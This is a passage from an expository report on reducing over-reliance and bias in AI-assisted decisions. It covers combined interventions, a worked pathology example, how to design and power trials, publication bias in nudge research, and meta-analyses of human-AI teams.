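| Confirmation bias † | Considering the opposite | People look for contrary evidence | Moderate without AI, weak with it | A comparison can make a wrong AI answer more persuasive |
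| Outcome bias | Required AI advice on the odds of each option | Attention moves from the last result to the odds | Weak to moderate (one large experiment by BIT, with many dropouts) | People may follow wrong advice just as readily |
| Sunk cost effect | Required AI advice on future costs and benefits | Past spending drops out of the comparison | Weak to moderate (the same experiment) | People may need the advice every time |
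| Decoy effect | None | – | BIT's AI advice tripled the effect | The AI recommends the option that the decoy favours |
| Over-reliance | A click, a wait or a first answer before the advice | People think before they follow | Mixed (Buçinca and colleagues' designs cut it from 64% to 48%) | People also reject right advice |
| Overconfidence | Feedback on one's own accuracy | People see when they need help | Weak to moderate (*Are You Really Sure?* found less under-reliance) | People who were too modest may rely on the AI less well |
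| Following the AI on the wrong cases | Calibrated confidence for each case | People re-examine the doubtful cases | Mixed | It misleads when the AI is confident in its mistakes |

### Combining interventions

Two interventions can add up when each supplies something different that the decision requires. A doctor who reads that the AI is unsure still doesn't know whether she would do any better. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?*, Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) ran a preregistered experiment that combined the AI's stated uncertainty with information about what humans and the AI were each good at. Showing the uncertainty alone improved neither joint human-AI performance nor people's understanding of the AI. With the added information, participants kept significantly more of their right answers, and joint performance improved to some extent.

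At the clinic, such a display might read "AI unsure; doctors usually do better than the AI on scans taken after surgery", if the clinic's records supported it. The warning then comes with guidance about whom to trust. The clearest gain was in resisting wrong advice, so the clinic should check that its doctors don't also start rejecting correct advice. It should also try the guidance without the uncertainty display, in case the guidance accounts for most of the benefit.

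Adding information to an AI's prediction can bring a different benefit from the one the designer wanted. *Why not both?* (2025) had 112 people predict whether someone earned over $100,000. One group saw only the AI's prediction, the next also saw its probability, another also saw how many people in each income group the AI identified correctly, and the last also saw which features had influenced the prediction. Showing the probability was enough to raise accuracy, mainly when the person was unsure and the AI was confident. Showing the features did not raise accuracy further, but people who saw them understood the AI better and could predict more of its answers. A clinic might therefore show such explanations in training but not in daily use.

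A question may also work better with a recommendation than alone. *Engaging with AI* (2025) first gave people an AI's suggestions and then added another form of support. It reports that adding either the AI's confidence or questions from the AI made people follow more right suggestions and fewer wrong ones. Asking people for feedback left their reliance about the same. Practice may explain part of these gains, because the researchers compared an earlier phase with a later one. The result still contrasts with BIT's reflective chatbot, whose users received questions without a recommendation and hardly improved.

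Interventions that push in the same direction can overshoot. If each case has two possible answers, the effect of a warning on the number of right answers is:

gain = (fall in acceptance of wrong advice × disagreements where the AI is wrong) − (fall in acceptance of right advice × disagreements where the AI is right)

Suppose doctors disagree with the AI on 100 scans, and the AI is right on 62 of them. The doctors accept 80% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice. A warning cuts these figures to 72% and 40%. The doctors then reject about 3.8 more pieces of wrong advice (0.10 × 38) but also about 5.0 more pieces of right advice (0.08 × 62), a net loss of about 1.2 right answers. A second warning with the same proportional effect lowers acceptance to about 65% and 32% and brings the total loss to about 2.6. If the AI had been right on only 40 of the 100 scans, the two warnings together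 would have gained about 4.7 right answers, so warnings that help the users of one AI can harm the users of a more accurate one.

In other combinations, the interventions conflict. A doctor who sees a base rate beside a calibrated probability may count the same information twice, and a contrastive explanation can undo the protection of answering before seeing the AI's advice. If a strong counter-argument appears beside "95% sure", the doctor has to guess which to believe. Even compatible additions take time to read and add mental load, which increases anchoring, so a crowded screen could worsen the error it was meant to reduce.

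### A worked choice

Suppose a pathology laboratory has the task that Rosbach and colleagues studied, in which samples need at least 25% tumour cells to go on to DNA sequencing. Suppose also that its own check on old samples shows the same pattern as the experiment, with 38 harmful moves to the AI's side of the 25% line and 29 helpful ones.

A base rate would not help much. Knowing that 60% of samples pass tells a pathologist little about the one under the microscope, and her estimate might drift towards that figure. Asking for two reasons against the AI's number has the best evidence for reducing anchoring. The laboratory would gain about 12 right answers in 560 if this stopped half of the 38 harmful moves and a quarter of the 29 helpful ones, but would lose about two if it stopped a third of the harmful moves and half of the helpful ones. The experts already gave the AI's figure much more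 weight when it was better than their own, so an intervention that makes them discount every AI figure could reduce that skill.

The harmful moves can happen because a single number does not show how close the AI is to the 25% cutoff. For example, an expert who starts at 40% can follow the AI to 24% and reject a sample whose true share is 26%. A quantile dotplot with a line at 25% might put 9 of its 20 dots above the line. The expert could then see that the AI's estimate is almost no reason to reject the sample, even if it is a good reason to lower the first figure.

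The dots also help the pathologist decide whether to sequence. If sequencing a poor sample is three times as bad as needlessly requesting a new one, the laboratory should sequence only when the chance of at least 25% tumour cells exceeds 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. On the AI's evidence alone, that requires at least 16 of the 20 dots. With 9 dots, the pathologist needs strong evidence of her own to justify sequencing.

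The best choice for this laboratory is therefore the dotplot, shown after the pathologist has entered her own estimate. If her estimate and the AI's fall on different sides of the line, a colleague who has seen neither figure should decide, as in Berger's procedure. With 2,000 samples a year and disagreement on 15% of them, this would add 300 readings a year. The laboratory should also remove any countdown, since the experts gave the AI's figure more weight under time pressure. None of the experiments tested this exact combination, so the laboratory needs to try it on old samples first.

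The laboratory would have to stop showing the dots if their spread was equally narrow when the AI was right and when it was badly wrong. With an AI as uneven as the one in the experiment, a pathologist might see 20 dots on the wrong side of the line, which would make her more likely to abandon a right answer. The laboratory would then do better to keep the second reader and not show the AI's uncertainty.

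## How to test whether an intervention works

Before the laboratory adopts its dotplot or the clinic adopts a new screen, each needs results from the person alone, the AI alone, the person with plain AI advice, and the person with the advice and the intervention. Testing the AI alone requires no participants, because it can process the same cases.

Suppose a clinic finds that doctors alone are right on 80% of old scans, the AI alone on 88%, doctors with plain advice on 85%, and doctors who also see a contrastive explanation on 87%. If the clinic compared only the first and last figures, it would credit the explanation with seven points, although five came from the advice. If it didn't test the AI alone, it would not notice that its doctors still did slightly worse than the AI. Adding a group of doctors who have to pause for as long as the explanation takes to read would show how much of the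 gain comes from slowing down.

The clinic should randomly assign each doctor to one screen. It would need fewer doctors if each tried every screen, but habits from one screen could carry over to the next.

### The outcome and the costs of errors

The clinic should name one main outcome before it collects any data. If it tests ten unrelated outcomes and the intervention affects none of them, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

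In their work on conformal prediction, Hullman and colleagues gave two objections to judging decisions by their accuracy. The first is that a well-reasoned diagnosis can still turn out wrong through bad luck. This matters less when the clinic compares two groups that judge the same cases, because luck affects both groups alike. The second is that some errors do more harm than others. The clinic can allow for this by scoring each screen on total harm, for example by counting a missed cancer as equal to 20 false alarms.

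Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call people biased only if a perfect reasoner could have found the best answer from the same information. Participants therefore need to know how common each outcome is, how the AI's output relates to it, and how the researchers will score their answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that found fault with people's choices, only 10 had given participants enough information. In the others, people may have been pursuing different goals from the ones the researchers had in mind.

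The trial should end with new cases that everyone judges without AI. In the exercise experiment, contrastive explanations beat unilateral ones only when people judged without AI. The group that never had AI should judge these cases too, so that the clinic doesn't mistake improvement from practice for an effect of the screen.

### How many decisions a trial needs

Suppose the clinic wants to reduce over-reliance from 58%, the rate in the exercise experiment, to 48%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If all decisions were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

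(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.58 × 0.42 + 0.48 × 0.52) ÷ (0.58 − 0.48)² ≈ 390

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. But one person's decisions resemble each other, since some people follow nearly everything and others almost nothing. With ten decisions per person and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number of people in each group is:

390 × [1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05] ÷ 10 ≈ 57

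If the correlation is 0.2, the clinic needs about 110 people per group. Having each person make more decisions can only partly make up for having fewer people. With 100 decisions each instead of ten, and a correlation of 0.05, the clinic would still need 24 people per group. Detecting a fall of five points instead of ten takes about four times as many people.

Only cases in which the AI is wrong count towards these totals. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a doctor has to judge 50 scans to see ten AI errors. If the clinic counts only the errors on scans she first judged correctly, and those are half of the errors, she needs 100 scans.

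The AI errors in a test are a sample of the errors the AI can make. If all 57 doctors see the same ten, the clinic learns a lot about those ten scans but less about the errors the AI will make next year. Giving different doctors different scans helps with this.

### How much a perfect user could gain

Even a large trial can find no effect if the display being tested could improve decisions only slightly. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, recommend calculating beforehand how well a perfect user would do with and without the display. In their example, someone decides each night whether to salt a car park. They lose 10 points if they salt and it doesn't freeze, and 100 if they don't salt and it does. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its uncertainty varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, each equally often.

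| What the person does | Average score per night |
|---|---|
| Ignores the display and never salts | −7.96 |
| Salts on the two riskiest kinds of night | −5.69 |
| Salts on all but the safest kind of night | −6.87 |
| Always salts | −9.20 |

The first two scores come from Wu and colleagues, and the other two are calculated from the same costs. The second row is the best possible score, so the display can add at most 2.27 points. Someone who salts on all but the safest nights gains 1.09 points, or 48% of that maximum. A display that showed only the forecast low would add nothing, because the low never changes.

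The calculation can also show that incentives are too weak. If participants earned a dollar per night plus a cent for every point, with losses deducted, a perfect user would earn 94.3 cents with the display and 92.0 cents without it. With only 2.3 cents at stake, people might ignore the display, so their poor scores would be weak evidence about its design.

After the trial, Wu and colleagues distinguish between participants who could not tell the cases apart and those who could but acted on them badly. For example, a participant might read the display carefully but halve every probability. She reports 8% on the riskiest nights and never salts, so she scores no better than someone who ignored the display. Anyone who knew her habit could double her figures and choose perfectly, so she needs help scaling her estimates rather than a clearer chart.

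*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) extends this approach to explanations of an AI's output. A perfect reasoner who already has all the facts of a case gains nothing from an explanation computed from those facts and the AI's prediction. The explanation can only help real people notice or use information that is already available. The researchers therefore calculate how much perfect use of the facts would improve decisions, then how much of that improvement people already achieve on their own, before measuring what the explanation adds. In a medical example, perfect use of the patient's data raised the score by about 25%, so there was room for an explanation to help. A doctor who knows something that isn't in the data could score higher than the calculated maximum.

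The actual gain from AI assistance can be much smaller than the possible gain. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake videos. They estimated that the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information, people's unaided answers about 15%, and the answers people gave after seeing the AI's predictions about 30%.

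The same researchers then used the method to design a display. In a preregistered experiment, 421 people guessed house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate AIs. One AI used two facts about each house that participants could see but not interpret. With this AI, average errors fell by 6.0 percentage points without an explanation, 5.9 with an ordinary one, and 6.9 when the screen also highlighted the facts on which the AI could add most. With the other AI, which used only facts that people could interpret, errors fell by 5.3 points with the highlights, less than its average of 6.0 across all three displays. Some of the improvement in every group may come from seeing the same house a second time.

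### Results that mislead

Questionnaires are quick, but the screen people rate highest may not be the one that leads to the best decisions. In the exercise experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a predicted foil felt more competent and more in control than people whose own answer served as the foil, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or learning. Whether doctors like a screen is still worth measuring as a separate outcome if they can switch it off. Confidence is also a poor substitute for accuracy, because people can become more confident in wrong answers.

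In many experiments, the AI is wrong on half the cases, which gives researchers more errors to study. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong advice that people follow from 58% to 48%, and the share of right advice they follow from 90% to 87%. If the AI is wrong on half of 100 two-answer cases, the warning leads to 3.5 more right answers. If it is wrong on 5 of them, as it might be in daily use, the warning leads to 2.4 fewer. The clinic can do this calculation for its own AI, but the result holds only if people behave the same way when errors are rare, and they may stop looking for them. At least one group should therefore work with a realistic error rate, even though each doctor would need 200 scans to see ten errors.

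Uneven drop-out can make an intervention seem to work when it doesn't, and in BIT's chatbot experiment far more people left the groups that had to use the chatbot. Suppose everyone given plain advice finishes, and they over-rely 58% of the time. With the intervention, a fifth of participants drop out and the rest over-rely 48% of the time, an apparent benefit of 10 percentage points. If those who left would have over-relied 80% of the time, the rate for the whole group would be 54%, and the benefit only about 4 points. The clinic should report how many people left each group and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

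An average gain can also hide losses for some people. If 70 junior doctors each gain six points of accuracy from a screen and 30 senior doctors each lose four, the average gain is three points, and the clinic might give the screen to everyone. Detecting a difference between two equal halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A small trial that reports no difference between juniors and seniors was probably too small to detect one.

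Testing with lay people instead of doctors adds further uncertainty, because lay people may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation. It is hard to say whether this makes an intervention look more or less effective than it is, so the last test before adoption should use the clinic's own staff.

### What happened to the evidence on nudges

Even good trials can mislead as a group if the ones with disappointing results go unpublished. This has happened in research on nudges. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which would put the average nudged person ahead of two-thirds of the comparison group.

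Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected the same data for the tendency to publish positive results. The average effect fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. For nudges that give information, which most resemble the displays in AI tools, it fell from 0.25 to zero. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another correction and got an average of −0.01.

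Maier and colleagues' finding of "no evidence" leaves open whether nudges work on average. In their main analysis, the data fitted an average effect of zero and an average effect above zero about equally well. The effects also varied a great deal, so some nudges may work even if the average effect is zero.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) uses this variation to defend nudging. Both corrections assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve, so they imply that there are many harmful nudges that nobody published. The data would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing and a few worked well. Without the bell-curve assumption, Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among the positive results, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair reply to anyone who says nudges never work, but it is less useful to someone designing a new screen, because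 the average of the positive results is positive almost by construction and the designer doesn't know in advance whether the screen will be among them.

In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object to any such average because it combines studies too different to compare. A designer would learn more from a few trials of similar displays than from hundreds of trials of cafeteria portions and pension forms.

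Researchers can avoid the bias from selective publication by using trials that were recorded whether or not they succeeded. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) analysed all 126 trials run by two large American nudge units, which covered 23 million people. The nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. If a study is so small that only an estimated effect of at least six points would be significant, and journals publish only significant results, a nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points will be published only when chance makes it look at least four times as strong.

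Later work has not supported the larger figures. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025) combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, boosts, incentives and similar measures, and correction lowered the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06 standard deviations. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes another synthesis, of 14 meta-analyses with about 30 million participants, in which the corrected effect of nudges was indistinguishable from zero. That synthesis could not establish in which settings nudges work, and most of the meta-analyses were of poor quality.

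Most nudges are meant to change what people do, while a display for AI advice is meant to make them more accurate, so these percentages don't carry over. But many experiments on AI advice are also small, and journals are likewise more likely to publish positive results. A clinic planning a trial around a published ten-point effect should allow for a real effect of five points or less.

### People and AI together

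Most interventions in AI-assisted decisions aim to make the person and the AI better together than either is alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested how often this happens by pooling experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Two years later they repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*). The effects are in standard deviations:

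| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The −0.35 estimate comes from only 171 results, because most of the newer experiments did not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign of selective publication, although a standard check found no missing studies.

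The 2024 review attributes some of the variation to whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with AI 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with AI 90%. Across the review, combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, better AI will make it harder for a display to lift the pair above the AI alone.

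In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference. In the 2026 review, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, and crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in new experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. To learn what an explanation adds to a particular AI's advice, the clinic still needs a comparison group that receives only the advice.

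### Lasting effects and real work

Few experiments last long enough to show whether people get used to an intervention. Buçinca and colleagues tested learning only in the short term, and the 2026 review could not establish effects on learning or the retention of skills. An intervention's effects may well change over time. Bo and colleagues warned that people may stop noticing a fixed disclaimer, and the chess students who could ask for help did so increasingly often over 12 weeks. Buçinca and colleagues cite a firm where accountants' loss of skill became apparent only when the firm discontinued a system they had used for years.

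Research on nudges for clinicians has the same gap. *Enhancing goals of care discussions* (a review of prompts to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes) found that such prompts multiplied the odds of a conversation by about four. But in a new setting, they could plausibly multiply the odds by anything from 0.37, a large decrease, to 47. None of the randomised trials had a low risk of bias, and the pooled figure leaves out studies that reported only long-term outcomes.

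A clinic can look for habituation by analysing each month separately. If a warning cuts over-reliance by 12 points in the first month but only 2 in the sixth, a six-month average of about 7 would make the effect look lasting. Each month needs enough cases of its own, so a small clinic may have to compare the first three months with the last three.

It could also hide the intervention on a random tenth of scans. If doctors do equally well on those, either they have stopped using it or they have learned to do without it. Including a few doctors who never had the intervention would help distinguish the two. If they do worse than the other doctors on the same scans, the others have probably learned something.

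The right answers are harder to obtain in daily work. A clinic soon learns whether a woman it called back has cancer, but it may take years to learn that it missed a cancer. If it counts only cases with confirmed outcomes, a display that makes doctors call back fewer women will seem to reduce false alarms without causing more missed cancers. The clinic can avoid this error by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into the doctors' ordinary lists, including some on which the AI was wrong.
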